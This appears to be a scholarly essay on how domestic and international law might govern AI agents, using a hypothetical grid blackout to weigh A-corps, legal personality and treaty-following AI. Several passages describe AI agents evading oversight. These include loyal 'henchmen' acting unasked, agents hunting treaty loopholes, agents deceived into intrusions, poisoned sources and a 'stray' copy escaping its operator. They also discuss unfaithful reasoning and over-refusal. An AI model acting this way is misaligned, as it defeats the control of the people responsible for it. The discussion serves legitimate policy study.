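Lynn LoPucki, a legal scholar, wants to ban algorithms from running businesses, arguing that they would be useful mostly for crime. Owners might also set up A-corps with almost no assets. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, under which owners risk only what they have invested, partly to encourage people to use the new form. They rely on courts to reach the owners' own money if an A-corp has too little capital or serves as a cover for fraud. But a fine of 30 would deter an A-corp with 2 in its account as little as it did the disposable copy. Requiring minimum capital or insurance would deal with this better than a lawsuit after the blackout.

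A harder problem is that the system identifies AI agents by what they sign. This works for contracts and payments, where the other side can refuse to deal with anyone who lacks a valid token, but a break-in requires no token. Copy 40 could enter the substation with a stolen password and leave no trace of its A-corp. Arbel and colleagues suggest that governments may have to make A-corps compulsory and enforce this at points AI agents cannot avoid, such as access to computing power. A data centre operator that rented machines only to registered A-corps would at least know which A-corp had rented the machine used in the attack. An AI agent running on its owner's machines, or on stolen ones, would escape this check.

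### Full legal personality

An A-corp is a legal person, but the AI agents inside it are not. *From Slaves to Synths?* (Chesterman, 2026) distinguishes two grounds for giving an AI agent legal personality of its own. The instrumental ground is that the status is useful, as it is for companies, which can own things and appear in court. The inherent ground is that the entity deserves it, as human beings do because they are human.

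In 2017 the European Parliament relied on instrumental grounds when it asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. Chesterman objects that this could undermine accountability. If a driverless car were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to sue the car, which owns nothing. Companies also differ from AI systems because they consist of human beings and act through them. Chesterman prefers stricter duties of oversight, traceable code and compulsory financial security. For limited uses such as trading or logistics, he would let AI systems act on behalf of humans but never in their own name.

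Inherent grounds depend on qualities of the AI system itself, and Chesterman finds no evidence that any present system is conscious. A 2014 New York case shows how awkward the tests can be. The court accepted that chimpanzees are intelligent but refused to treat them as legal persons because they cannot bear legal duties. Critics pointed out that babies cannot bear legal duties either. AI agents might do well on the court's test because they can read and follow a statute, but that would not be a reason to think they can suffer.

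Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, make a different case for legal personality. The law distinguishes subjects, which have rights and duties, from objects, which do not. Treating something as an object works if people control it and can predict what it will do. But people may want to marry their companion robots, free them or leave them an inheritance, and they argue that courts that keep treating the robots as objects will produce contradictory rulings. Alexander and colleagues would therefore regard some future systems as persons, if they are advanced enough and distinct enough from one another. The second condition brings back the counting problem. The inheritance argument is also weaker than it looks, because people already provide for their pets through trusts, and the pets remain property.

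Chesterman thinks that most legal systems could make AI systems legal persons, but that none has to and none should at present. His larger warning is that humans might not always be the ones deciding. Licences, fines and prohibitions work because the state can enforce them. If AI systems came to exceed humans in every field, legal personality might depend less on how clever they were than on whether humans had kept their "own moral and institutional sovereignty", meaning their ability to make and enforce the rules.

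A government could also find an experiment with AI persons hard to end. The category of legal persons has rarely shrunk, and Chesterman observes that regimes that took the status away have been among the most despicable. The same concern applies to legal actors. O'Keefe counts it as an advantage that a legislature could later add rights to their duties, but adding rights would be much easier than removing them.

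### What would change for A and B

These proposals would mainly change whom B's grid operator could sue and how well B could prove what had happened. They would not change A's promise to keep AI agents out of B's grid, because international law alone determines whether a state has broken its obligations, and a state cannot rely on its own law to excuse a breach.

If a private company's AI agent had caused the blackout, the grid operator could sue in A's courts, and a law like AB 316 there would prevent the company from using the agent's autonomy as a defense. If A's cyber command had run the agent, A might claim state immunity, and B would do better to rely on the treaty.

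Making AI agents legal actors would let A directly forbid them to enter foreign power grids. If A's courts ruled that an agent had broken this law, the ruling would be useful evidence for B, though it would not prove a breach of the treaty. The agent would still have no assets to pay for a transformer.

An A-corp would give the grid operator a defendant with a name, an owner and perhaps some money, but it might also make B's claim against A harder to establish. The International Law Commission treats a company as separate from the state that owns it unless the company exercises governmental authority or the state uses it to achieve a particular result. If the cyber command had put its AI agents into an A-corp, A could argue that the A-corp acted alone, and B would have to prove that A had been using it. A could make the same argument if the AI agent had full legal personality.

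A could instead use its domestic law to name the AI agent an organ of the state. As under Pacholska's proposal for weapons, the agent's own conduct would then count as A's, even when it went beyond its instructions. But a state has little reason to do this unless another state insists, so B might ask for it in the next treaty.

The status A chooses does not bind other states. Foreign courts may well recognise it in private disputes. Chesterman cites a 1991 English case that recognised the legal personality of an Indian temple, so an A-corp registered in A could perhaps be sued in B. But B would not have to accept the A-corp's bank balance as full payment for B's substation, or treat the AI agent as answerable in A's place. A person under A's law would also not automatically have international legal personality, because that depends on more than one state's law.

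## Treaties that AI agents are built to follow

Giving an AI agent a new status under one state's law would do little for the other state in an agreement. *Treaty-Following AI*, a paper by Matthijs Maas and Tobi Olasunkanmi for the Institute for Law & AI, proposes changing the agent's behaviour instead. States would agree on a text, which the paper calls an AI-guiding treaty, and then build their AI agents to follow instructions loyally except where doing so would violate the treaty.

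The aim is for the AI agents themselves to carry out the commitment. Normally B has to trust A's officials or send inspectors, who may see things that A wants to keep secret. If A's agents refuse to enter the grid no matter who orders them to, B needs to know much less about what A's officials order.

Maas and Olasunkanmi are particularly worried about AI agents that are loyal to their state but indifferent to its treaties, which they call "henchmen". State A's henchman might enter state B's grid unasked because it calculated that A would benefit. B could not tell this from a deliberate attack and would probably assume it was one, so A would have trouble making credible promises even if it meant to keep them. Human officials are a partial safeguard because they may have scruples, talk to the press or fear prosecution. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite experiments in which machines complied with requests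 to cheat far more often than human helpers did.

### From the text to the refusal

Suppose A and B amend their treaty to require that they build their military AI agents this way, and A's cyber command again tells an agent to map B's networks. Maas and Olasunkanmi sketch a procedure that uses the agent's chain of thought, the working notes a reasoning model writes before it acts.

The agent first checks its goal. The treaty does not forbid mapping networks, so the agent accepts the task, but it notes that B's networks include the power grid. Hours later, it finds a password for the substation's control system. Before using the password, the agent looks for the relevant clause, which bans running AI agents inside the other state's grid. It is unclear whether the clause applies, because the agent is running on A's servers and would only be sending commands to the substation. The agent considers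 the plausible readings and, if the text does not settle the matter, consults other sources the treaty allows, such as arbitral rulings. It then estimates how likely using the password is to breach the treaty. If the risk is higher than the treaty allows, the agent does not use the password and looks for another way to do the job, perhaps by marking the substation on the map as unexplored.

A and B would have to choose the acceptable risk carefully. If the treaty allowed any step with up to a 5% chance of breach, an agent that took a thousand steps at that limit would be expected to commit fifty breaches. A limit on the risk of the whole operation would be safer. Because a full legal analysis of every step would be slow and expensive, Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that agents could use rules of thumb for routine steps, as people do, and reuse the stored reasoning of agents that had met similar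 cases.

An agent like this is more than a tool, since it can refuse the officer who started it. A speed limiter also overrides a driver, but it only compares two numbers, whereas the agent has to interpret a text. The agent is still not a party, because it has promised nothing and owes B nothing. If it enters the grid anyway, A has broken its promise. Maas and Olasunkanmi treat the treaty as a technical constraint, much like the written principles that AI companies already use to shape their models. They do not expect the agent to respect the law or fear punishment.

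Building AI agents to follow a treaty is a smaller change than O'Keefe's proposal to make them legal actors, with duties but no rights. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, report that some participants thought this status might draw attention away from developers. Others thought that an AI agent accused of breaking a duty would need some rights, such as a right to appeal. Neither objection applies to a treaty-following agent, because it has no duties. The text need not bind the states either, since they could issue a joint statement with no legal force and still build their agents to treat it as binding.

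### Four ways to settle the agent's status

Maas and Olasunkanmi think an agent could refuse to violate a treaty even if nobody settled its legal status, since it only has to check whether an act is compatible with the treaty's text. They still compare four ways of settling that status, because they want the state to be responsible for an agent that fails to refuse.

A special liability regime, like the one for space objects, would make states liable for their AI agents under rules written for the purpose. Maas and Olasunkanmi would keep this option open, but they expect it to be slow and do not want it to delay the treaties.

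International legal personality would give the agents a standing of their own. International law does not rule this out, and it has given some rights or duties to international organisations, individuals and armed groups. But all of these are human beings or act through them, and states have generally withheld the status even from companies. The stronger objection is that it would defeat the purpose of the treaty, which is to give B a commitment from A. If the agent were legally separate from A, A could say that somebody else had broken the treaty, and it would have less reason to build the agent properly. Negotiators would also have to decide whether the agents should be parties. The status would add very little in return, because the agent already follows the text by design.

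State A could also make the agent a person under its own law and name it an organ of the state. That would settle that the agent's acts are attributable to A, and if A registered such agents, State B could trace them more easily. But every state joining the treaty might first have to make a controversial change to its domestic law.

Maas and Olasunkanmi prefer to attribute the agent's conduct to the state without making the agent a legal person. They argue mainly that the agent depends completely on the state's computing resources and acts under the state's effective control. The claim of effective control is hard to reconcile with their fear of henchmen, which are dangerous because they act without orders. They reply that a state controls a militia by threatening to withdraw support, but can shut down an AI agent while it is working. That is true only if somebody is watching the agent. They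 also see a "responsibility gap" in present law, but the gap is doubtful in the case of A's cyber command, because an organ of the state was using the agent.

A and B could avoid the argument by writing in the treaty that the conduct of any AI system deployed under a party's jurisdiction or control counts as that party's conduct. Read literally, this would also cover private companies' systems, so A would be responsible if an AI system escaped from a company's security test.

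### An agent that reasons its way out

An agent able to interpret a treaty might also conclude that the treaty doesn't apply to it. Maas and Olasunkanmi describe the argument it could make. The agent is not a subject of international law and could not have signed the treaty. If the law does not treat it as acting for a state, it does not share that state's obligations either. And its developers aligned it to the treaty, not to the national laws that implement the treaty. The agent could claim to be no more bound than a private company is by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

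A model might not argue like this. Developers have trained models on principles inspired by the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, and such texts can guide a model even though they don't legally bind it. But a loyal agent has a motive to look for loopholes, and so does the official who writes its instructions. Kolt quotes a prediction that an AI system told to make as much profit as legally possible would find new "hacks", including some that humans couldn't understand.

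Maas and Olasunkanmi would close the loophole with a clause stating that the treaty covers the parties' use of particular AI agents, identified by registered model family or by instance. Such a list goes out of date with every new model, so A and B would also want the general sentence on attribution. An agent trying to get round the treaty could still reinterpret "run" or "grid". A clear statement of the treaty's purpose would help, because the Vienna Convention requires interpreters to read a treaty's words in the light of its object and purpose.

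### Whether models can interpret a treaty

The proposal assumes that AI agents are good enough lawyers. Evidence for this comes from the Philip C. Jessup competition, in which law students argue an invented dispute before a mock International Court of Justice. The organisers brought in two researchers in 2024 to test AI models, according to *From Bench Briefs to Bots* (2025), a notice from ILSA, the student association behind the competition. *GenAI as an International Lawyer* (Charlotin and Ridi, 2025) reports that Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o wrote ten complete memorials (written pleadings) with minimal human help. The organisers mixed these with the students' work without the judges' knowledge. The AI memorials consistently earned average to superior scores, and a few came close to perfect, but the judges also noted factual errors, invented citations and superficial legal analysis.

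However, the experiment tested advocacy, and an agent that follows treaties needs judgement. A memorial makes the best case for one side, and an agent that can do this very well for A would also be good at arguing that A's treaty permits whatever A wants.

In *Large Language Models and International Law*, Deeks and Hollis tested how ChatGPT and Meta AI analyse customary law, which requires a general practice of states and evidence that states follow it because they regard it as law. ChatGPT described this test correctly and gave sensible answers on torture and the death penalty. But when Deeks and Hollis asked for sources showing that several African, Asian and Latin American states accept responsibility for private actors they control, ChatGPT cited only a report by a human rights centre in Pretoria on violence and discrimination against gay, lesbian, bisexual and transgender people in Africa.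 The report used the phrase "effective control" once and contained no evidence of what those states did or believed. When asked how it reached its answers, ChatGPT recited the correct test again. Deeks and Hollis concluded that it was simulating the analysis without reviewing the evidence.

A treaty-following agent would have an easier task because it has the treaty's text. It would still need evidence of how the parties have applied the treaty, which the Vienna Convention requires interpreters to consider.

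These were 2024 models, and their successors are much stronger. O'Keefe and colleagues report that GPT-5 scored almost twenty percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 on a leading legal benchmark, and that OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades on law school exams, where GPT-3.5 had earned no better than a B. But a model that gives better answers does not necessarily state its real reasons for them. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite research in which larger and more capable reasoning models gave less faithful accounts of their reasoning on many tasks.

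More recent tests of interpretation have had mixed results. In *Classifying Interpretive Canons at the Sentence Level*, Ringe (2026) had four models identify the methods of interpretation used in decisions of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. Their average scores ranged from 70.4 to 79.2 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Arguments from wording were usually the easiest to identify, and systematic arguments, which interpret a rule through its place among other rules, were usually the hardest. Treaty interpreters also need systematic arguments, though recognising one in a judgment is a different skill from making one. In *Prompting from the bench* (2025, revised May 2026), Purushothama, Min and colleagues argue that large-scale training on text does not adequately prepare models to analyse ordinary meaning, the starting point for interpretation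 under the Vienna Convention. Maas and Olasunkanmi reply that a treaty's ordinary meaning also depends on context and purpose, so a model does not have to rely on general usage alone.

How a question is framed can matter too. *Large Language Models and the Treaty Interpretation Game*, an event notice from the American Society of International Law, describes asking ChatGPT whether microscopic animals aboard a spacecraft that crashed on the Moon were "harmful contamination" under the Outer Space Treaty. ChatGPT gave a competent but unremarkable answer when asked to respond as an international lawyer, and a different one when told to play the Vienna Convention's principles as cards in a game. If framing can change the answer, A's officers could look for a framing that gets them permission.

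### Whether the refusal would hold

In *Mind the Gap*, Osmond and Jego (2026) argue that safeguards should restrict what an agent can reach, through access permissions and sealed-off environments, rather than work through its chain of thought. A language model predicts text, they say, so asking it to reflect on the law before acting is "merely advanced prompt engineering".

This is good advice, but it does not replace interpretation. A could block its agents from every computer in B's grid only if it knew which computers those were, and B is very unlikely to give a rival's cyber command a list. Barriers also fail, as they did at several AI developers in 2026. A sensible treaty would require both barriers and interpretation, so that an agent that got past a barrier by mistake would still have a reason to stop.

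An agent may also fail to refuse an illegal operation because it has been misinformed. Anthropic's models broke into real systems after the company told them they were in a simulation. An officer at A's cyber command could tell an agent that the substation was a replica in A's own laboratory, and the agent might break in without suspecting that it was violating the treaty. Dividing the work among several agents causes a similar problem. Maas and Olasunkanmi point out that each agent in a team may find its own part lawful and blame the illegal result on the others. A and B could forbid officials to mislead their agents and require each agent to consider the operation as a whole.

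Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, discuss a similar idea: AI systems that refuse to violate international agreements. They thought this was probably feasible for the systems of the time, given a few years of research and substantial effort, but might be extremely difficult for future systems. Maas and Olasunkanmi admit that today's agents are probably too unreliable for their proposal.

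Refusing too often would also be a failure. O'Keefe and colleagues describe an autonomous weapon that wrongly refuses to engage a lawful target and endangers the soldiers who rely on it. Armed forces that fear this will press for a high tolerance of legal risk, which weakens the promise to the other side.

### When the two sides' agents disagree

Even if both states' agents are honest and competent, they may interpret the treaty differently. A's agent reads "run inside" as covering only software that runs on B's machines, so it sends commands from A's servers. B's agent reads the words as covering any AI agent that operates the other side's equipment, so it refuses to do the same to A. Both readings are arguable. Maas and Olasunkanmi doubt that states would deploy agents that always chose the most impartial reading, since foreign ministries already expect their lawyers to favour their own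 state where the law is open to interpretation. They think the parties might accept small differences, but this one would leave only B's grid open to the other side's agent.

Better drafting would prevent some of these disputes. The Vienna Convention lets parties give a term a special meaning, and they could define terms in detail because AI agents can consult a far longer text than any diplomat could keep in mind. The treaty could also set up an arbitral body whose rulings are final and which could decide hypothetical cases before agents face real ones. A and B could ask it in advance whether sending commands from outside counts as running an agent inside.

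The parties might come to resent such an arbitral body. The Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization took on a larger role in interpreting trade agreements than some members wanted, and it stopped hearing appeals in 2019 after the United States blocked new appointments. Maas and Olasunkanmi accept that an arbitral body that strayed too far from the parties' intentions might lead them to leave the treaty.

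Someone could also tamper with the sources that agents consult. Maas and Olasunkanmi describe the Pravda network, which published up to 10,000 pro-Russian articles a day, probably to influence chatbots. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated its false narratives at least a third of the time. A state could similarly flood the internet with false accounts of how the parties applied a treaty. The remedy is to let the agents rely only on authenticated records.

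### Reservations and withdrawal

A reservation is a statement by which a state excludes or changes the effect of a treaty provision for itself. In a treaty with many parties, reservations would leave different states' agents following different versions. Maas and Olasunkanmi see no great difficulty as long as each agent can identify which version applies to its state.

They raise withdrawal only as an open question, and it is probably the harder one. If A leaves the treaty lawfully, it will expect its agents to stop refusing, so the exit clause determines how long the commitment lasts. B would want a long notice period during which A's agents stayed bound.

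Suspension is a bigger problem because it can be quick. If B seriously breaks the treaty, A may be entitled to suspend it. But if A's agents take an officer's word that B has done so, any officer can release them from the treaty by lying. To prevent this, A and B could have the agents treat the treaty as in force until an independent register recorded otherwise. A would then have to wait for the register or use human hackers, even if B really had attacked first, which many governments would find hard to accept.

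### Agents outside the treaty

The most obvious way to cheat is to keep one set of AI agents that follow the treaty and another that doesn't. A might run the second set from a different ministry, through a company that is private only in name, or in a hidden data centre. How B could check which agent A is using is a separate problem. Maas and Olasunkanmi ask whether a treaty should cover every AI agent a state deploys, so that A could not switch to another department's agents, but their analysis covers only agents deployed in specific domains. They also say a treaty could require each state to make companies deploy only treaty-following agents, or hold the state responsible for every AI agent operating from its territory.

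They also point out that large data centres are hard to hide, since other states can monitor electricity use and gather intelligence in the usual ways. This is reassuring about large numbers of secretly run AI agents, but much less so about a single agent, which anyone can run on a few machines with downloaded weights. A single agent was enough to switch off the substation.

The treaty would still make an intrusion harder to pass off as an accident. If A's declared agents reliably refused to enter the grid, and B traced an AI agent in its substation to A's cyber command, A could not plausibly say that a mapping tool had strayed. Someone in A would have chosen to run an agent without the safeguard, or to deceive one that had it.

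## What makes an entity a party to an international agreement

When A's treaty-following agent refuses to enter the grid, it keeps a promise that A made. To make B a promise of its own, the agent would need treaty-making capacity, which is the ability to conclude agreements governed by international law. This is narrower than international legal personality. Human beings have some legal personality, because they have rights under human rights treaties and international courts can imprison them for war crimes, but no private person can conclude a treaty.

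### What the conventions leave open

Article 6 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* gives every state the capacity to conclude treaties and mentions no other entity. The International Law Commission's 1962 draft also covered agreements made by "other subjects of international law", but the Commission limited the text to states a few years later. Article 3 retains part of the broader approach. It preserves the legal force of agreements with those other subjects and keeps the Convention's rules in place between any states that join them. If states A and B and an AI agent all signed one text, the Convention would still govern what A and B owed each other. The agent's own promise would have force under international law only if the agent was already a subject of international law, and Article 3 doesn't explain how an entity becomes one.

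States adopted a second convention, the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties between States and International Organizations* (1986), for treaties made by bodies such as the United Nations. Its preamble describes the capacity to make treaties as necessary for organisations to perform their functions. Under Article 6, each organisation's own rules determine which treaties it may conclude. The convention covers only intergovernmental organisations, so companies and charities do not qualify, even if they work internationally.

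The UN register lists 44 parties to the 1986 Vienna Convention on treaties involving international organisations. The convention is not yet in force because 12 of those parties are organisations, which do not count towards the 35 states required. Some governments attached warnings, even though states had set up and funded these organisations themselves. Bulgaria declared that an organisation's treaty can create obligations for its member states only if they have agreed in advance. Senegal wrote that its signature did not recognise any right for organisations to be parties before the International Court of Justice.

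### Why the United Nations is a legal person

In 1948 members of Lehi, a Jewish militant group, killed Count Folke Bernadotte, the UN's mediator in Palestine. The General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the UN itself could claim compensation from the government responsible. The UN Charter did not say whether the UN was an international person, so in *Reparation for Injuries* (1949) the Court inferred the answer from the UN's work. Member states had given the UN organs and political tasks, had promised to assist it and carry out the Security Council's decisions, and had concluded agreements with it. The Court found that the UN could not do this work without a large measure of international personality, and that it had to be able to claim for harm to its staff, who could not work independently if they relied only on their own governments for protection.

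The Court held that the subjects of a legal system need not all be alike, and that their nature "depends upon the needs of the community". The UN was not a state, and it had only the rights and duties that its purposes and functions required. Israel was not yet a member when Bernadotte died, so the Court had to decide whether the UN was a legal person only for the states that had created it. It concluded that fifty states, representing the vast majority of the international community, could create an entity with a legal personality that non-members also had to recognize. In 1950 Israel paid the UN $54,628 in reparation.

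Supporters of AI personality can rely on the remark about the needs of the community, since it allows for kinds of legal subject that nobody has thought of yet. The rest of the reasoning helps them less, because the functions in *Reparation for Injuries* were public tasks that states had jointly entrusted to the UN, and the UN needed its own rights to perform them. A's cyber command also gave its AI agent a task, but the agent can map networks without holding any rights against B.

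The reasoning would fit better if A and B created a joint inspectorate, staffed entirely by AI systems, to check each other's data centres. The inspectorate would need a right of entry, protection from interference and perhaps the power to make agreements with other states, so on the Court's reasoning it could be an international person. The inspecting models would not be parties, just as the UN's staff are not, and A and B could replace them without changing the inspectorate's obligations. A human would still have to sign for the inspectorate, because the 1986 convention also defines full powers as a document designating "a person or persons".

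### The Holy See, rebels and an oil company

An entity can be a party to an international agreement without much territory or an ordinary population if states go on treating it as capable of making treaties. The Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church, was making treaties centuries before intergovernmental organisations existed. It had no recognised territory from 1870, when Italy took Rome, until 1929, when it acquired Vatican City. During that time Germany and Spain let Leo XIII mediate their dispute over the Caroline Islands, and the Holy See concluded agreements on the position of the Church with Latvia, Bavaria and Poland. Today it is a party to the Vienna Convention and to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

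The popes had ruled a state for over a thousand years, a history no newcomer has. Interpol, the international police organisation, is a more recent case. Police officials drew up its constitution in 1956, and states never ratified it as a treaty. Governments gradually began to treat Interpol as an international organisation anyway, and it is one of the twelve in the UN's register.

States have been much less generous to armed groups. Common Article 3, which appears in all four Geneva Conventions of 1949, sets minimum rules for civil wars and binds rebels as well as governments. It also urges both sides to bring more of the Conventions into force through "special agreements". The warring sides in Bosnia made one in May 1992, with the help of the International Committee of the Red Cross. Under the article's final clause, applying it does not affect the parties' legal status. Governments would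 not otherwise have risked making promises to rebels. The clause lets the two sides agree on matters such as the treatment of prisoners while still disputing the rebels' status.

In *Kallon and Kamara* (2004), the Special Court for Sierra Leone ruled that a peace accord between the government and a rebel army was not a treaty. In the Lomé accord of 1999, the government had promised an amnesty to the Revolutionary United Front. The UN, several regional organisations and other states also signed as "moral guarantors". Two defendants, Morris Kallon and Brima Bazzy Kamara, argued that the accord was a treaty and that the Court could not try them. The Court found that the rebels had duties under common Article 3 of the Geneva Conventions, but that these did not give them the capacity to make treaties. The government had been willing to deal with them, but no other state had recognised them as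 an entity with which it could enter into legal relations. The guarantors did not become parties by signing either. The accord was therefore an agreement under national law, and the amnesty did not prevent an international trial.

Antonio Cassese, the first president of the Yugoslavia tribunal, criticised the decision, arguing that rebels who control territory in a long, large-scale war can acquire international standing and make agreements under international law. The disagreement is about whether a group's actual power can give it that standing even when other states refuse to recognise it. But the Court was right to distinguish having duties from having the capacity to make treaties. The same distinction applies to O'Keefe's proposal, since giving AI agents legal duties, even international ones, would not let them make treaties.

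A company can be richer than many states and still lack the capacity to make treaties. In 1933, after Britain took a dispute between Iran and the Anglo-Persian Oil Company (later Anglo-Iranian) to the League of Nations, Iran gave the company a concession. When Iran nationalised its oil industry in 1951, Britain sued at the International Court of Justice. Iran had accepted the Court's jurisdiction only for disputes about treaties, so Britain argued that the concession was also a treaty between the two governments. In *Anglo-Iranian Oil* (1952) the Court called it "nothing more than a concessionary contract between a government and a foreign corporation". The British government had not signed it, and the League's involvement did not make it a treaty.

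Later arbitrators softened this a little. In *Texaco v. Libya* (1977), the arbitrator held that a state and a company can place a contract under international law, and that the company then has some international capacity for that contract. This does not make the company a party to treaties. An AI agent could not easily gain even this limited capacity today, because it cannot make its own contracts under national law.

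### Recognition by existing parties

These precedents suggest five tests for whether an entity can be a party. Existing parties must recognise it, and it must be able to consent and to keep its promises. It should have something to lose if it defaults, and its identity should last as long as the obligation. No treaty lists these tests, and courts have mostly looked at recognition. The other four are qualities a party would want in any treaty partner.

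We can apply them to two AI systems. One is A's AI agent, which runs on the cyber command's servers. The other is a stray, a copy of the agent that moved to rented machines in several countries after the cyber command shut down the original. It pays the rent by selling its services online, and no state controls it.

No state has recognised an AI system as a treaty partner. Saudi Arabia granted citizenship to Sophia, a humanoid robot, in 2017. Chesterman calls such gestures publicity stunts, and this one did not change how any government dealt with robots.

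Opinion among governments is moving the other way. On 30 November 2026, the British Prime Minister's Office called on nations to agree that humans must always retain control over AI systems (*We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to conclude a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to see when it goes wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve purposes such as science and medicine and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

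The Compact is only a proposal, and Burnham has not said whether it would be a treaty or a political declaration. Its central principle is hard to reconcile with treating AI systems as parties. A system that always does what people want cannot make a promise of its own, and the Compact's supporters would worry about one that could disobey its operators to keep a promise to B. A could avoid this conflict by building an AI agent to follow a treaty, because A would then have chosen the constraint.

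Pope Leo XIV, the head of the Holy See, is also opposed. In *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (2026), an address to a meeting of AI experts on 30 October, he said that machines are tools and not persons, because AI systems have no body and do not feel joy or pain. He added that giving them rights or legal personality could obscure human responsibility and leave victims to "confront a faceless entity". The quotation is from the English version that Marcus (2026) published with approval in *Report from the Vatican*.

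The argument about joy and pain matters less for treaties than for rights, because the UN has no feelings either. The argument about responsibility is serious, as the UN's own record shows. In 2010 its peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti, where about 10,000 people died. The UN refused to consider the victims' claims, and American courts upheld its immunity from their lawsuit. An international person can thus leave its victims with nobody to sue, even when people run it and states fund it.

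Leo XIV also called for effective international institutions, with shared standards, independent oversight and remedies for harm. An inspectorate such as A and B might create could fit that description if they remained responsible for what it did.

Some scholars think that AI systems could become international persons. Talimonchik (2021), in *The Prospects for the Recognition of the International Legal Personality of Artificial Intelligence*, holds that only states can confer this status, through a treaty or custom, and that the question arises only for autonomous general AI. States might first give AI systems the rights of companies in their national laws, until this practice became international custom. Or they might first reach a consensus in a body such as the UN or UNESCO and then enact it in national law.

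The first route is incomplete, because nearly every state already recognises companies as persons and this has not made them parties to treaties. Talimonchik concludes that companies are not subjects of international law and merely enjoy benefits that states have granted. An AI system with the rights of a company would then be no closer to being a party to B's treaty than Anglo-Iranian Oil was. The second route could work, but a UN resolution is usually only a recommendation, so later treaties or practice would need to support it.

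Talimonchik assumes that legal personality depends on recognition, but also lists rival theories that the scholar Roland Portmann identified. Under the "formal" theory, any entity becomes a person to the extent that international rules give it rights or duties, so a treaty that imposed a duty directly on AI agents would make them persons without a separate decision to recognize them. Under the "actor" theory, personality belongs to those who effectively take part in international affairs, so an AI system that negotiated, traded and attacked networks on its own behalf might qualify whether or not states approved. *Kallon and Kamara* is much closer to the recognition theory, which governments have an obvious interest in keeping.

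Tzimas, in *Artificial Intelligence as Global Commons and the "International Law Supremacy" Principle*, argues that legal personality under national law is tied to territory, since every person and company is located somewhere. A highly autonomous AI system spread across networks might have no such tie and be beyond every state's authority. Tzimas concludes that an international treaty would have to regulate its personality. Until then, increasingly autonomous systems could fall under rules like those for the deep seabed, which no state owns and which states manage for the benefit of all.

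The stray is less detached than this suggests. It runs on machines, and each machine is in some country whose police can seize it once they find it. Even if the stray were outside every state's territory, that would not mean it should be a party. Pirates operate on the high seas, and international law responded by letting every state arrest them. *Legal personality of artificial intelligence under international law* (Ivanova, 2019) compares AI agents with the existing subjects of international law and considers the danger of a "technical veil", similar to the corporate veil that separates a company from its owners.

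A single government could still recognize an AI system when others do not. Chesterman suggests an international charter to keep any one state from granting or denying AI systems recognition in a way that unsettles other states. Without such a charter, C could sign an agreement with the stray and call it a treaty. B, which had not joined the agreement, would not have to accept that description, but C's signature would be the kind of recognition by another state that the Sierra Leonean rebels lacked.

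### Consent

The Vienna Convention's rules on defective consent depend on other parties being able to tell which act expresses consent. They look for the signature of a minister or someone with full powers when dealing with a state, and at the organisation's rules when dealing with an organisation. A state's AI agent has no equivalent. If the state put the text to a thousand instances of the same model, and 970 accepted it while 30 refused, no rule would determine whether the majority bound the others. This counting problem has to be solved before there can be an agreement.

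Unanimous acceptance would not reassure B either, because A could retrain the model until it agreed, or instruct it to agree. Japan did something similar when it occupied Manchuria, set up the state of Manchukuo there in 1932 and then concluded a protocol with it that allowed Japanese troops to stay. The League of Nations refused to recognise Manchukuo, whose government depended on those troops. The agent would depend on A in a similar way, so B would have reason to treat its signature as A's.

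The stray does better on this test because nobody can retrain it at will and it could refuse an offer. Its consent could still be defective if a counterparty planted text that manipulated it or threatened to delete it. Article 52 makes a treaty void if a state procured it by the unlawful use of force, but it is hard to say what would count as unlawful force against software on a rented server. A peace treaty with a defeated aggressor can be valid even though the aggressor had little choice, so pressure alone would probably not invalidate the stray's promise.

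### Performance

The Lomé accord also shows why B would care about performance. In May 2000, ten months after promising peace, the rebels took about 500 UN peacekeepers hostage. Their leaders could sign the accord, but they either could not or would not make their fighters follow it.

The abilities an AI agent needs depend on what it promises. Any AI agent can in principle stay out of the grid, since that requires only restraint. But A's agent has neither the money to pay for a transformer nor the authority to stop other AI agents. It cannot reliably promise even its own restraint, because A can rewrite its instructions at any time.

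An entity can be a party even if it depends on others. The UN relies on its members for money and soldiers, but no single member can close it or rewrite its Charter. A alone, by contrast, can quickly shut down its agent or change the agent's rules. An AI system that several states ran jointly, under rules that none of them could change alone, would be more like the UN.

The stray is free of A, but it may not be able to control its own copies. If it runs forty of them and one enters the grid, it will have broken its promise without deciding to. It also needs electricity and servers that belong to other people, who could prevent it from keeping a promise by switching off a machine.

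### Something to lose

When one party materially breaches a treaty, the other's main remedy is to suspend or end it, which only works if the party in breach wanted something from the treaty. States normally do, and they also have property, trade and a reputation with other governments to lose. International organisations can pay compensation too. In 1965 the UN agreed to pay Belgium $1.5 million for harm its troops had done to Belgians in the Congo.

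The International Tin Council shows the risk of giving an international organisation its own legal personality. States created it to stabilise the price of tin. It bought tin on credit until October 1985, when it ran out of money while owing banks and metal brokers hundreds of millions of pounds. The creditors sued the member states, but in 1989 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the debts were the Council's and that its members were not liable for them. The members later settled by paying the creditors part of what they were owed.

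A could do the same with its AI agent. If the agent were the only party to the promise about the grid, B would have a claim against something with no assets, and A could cite a judgment in its defence. B should therefore insist that A remain a party as well. By analogy with Bulgaria's declaration about organisations, the agent's signature would not bind A unless A had agreed to it.

The stray has some money and rented machines, so a penalty could hurt it, but states can already seize these without a treaty. The stray would have more to lose by breaking an agreement than by ignoring it only if B could withdraw some benefit, such as leaving it alone. Whether governments should offer AI systems such benefits is a separate question.

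### An identity that lasts

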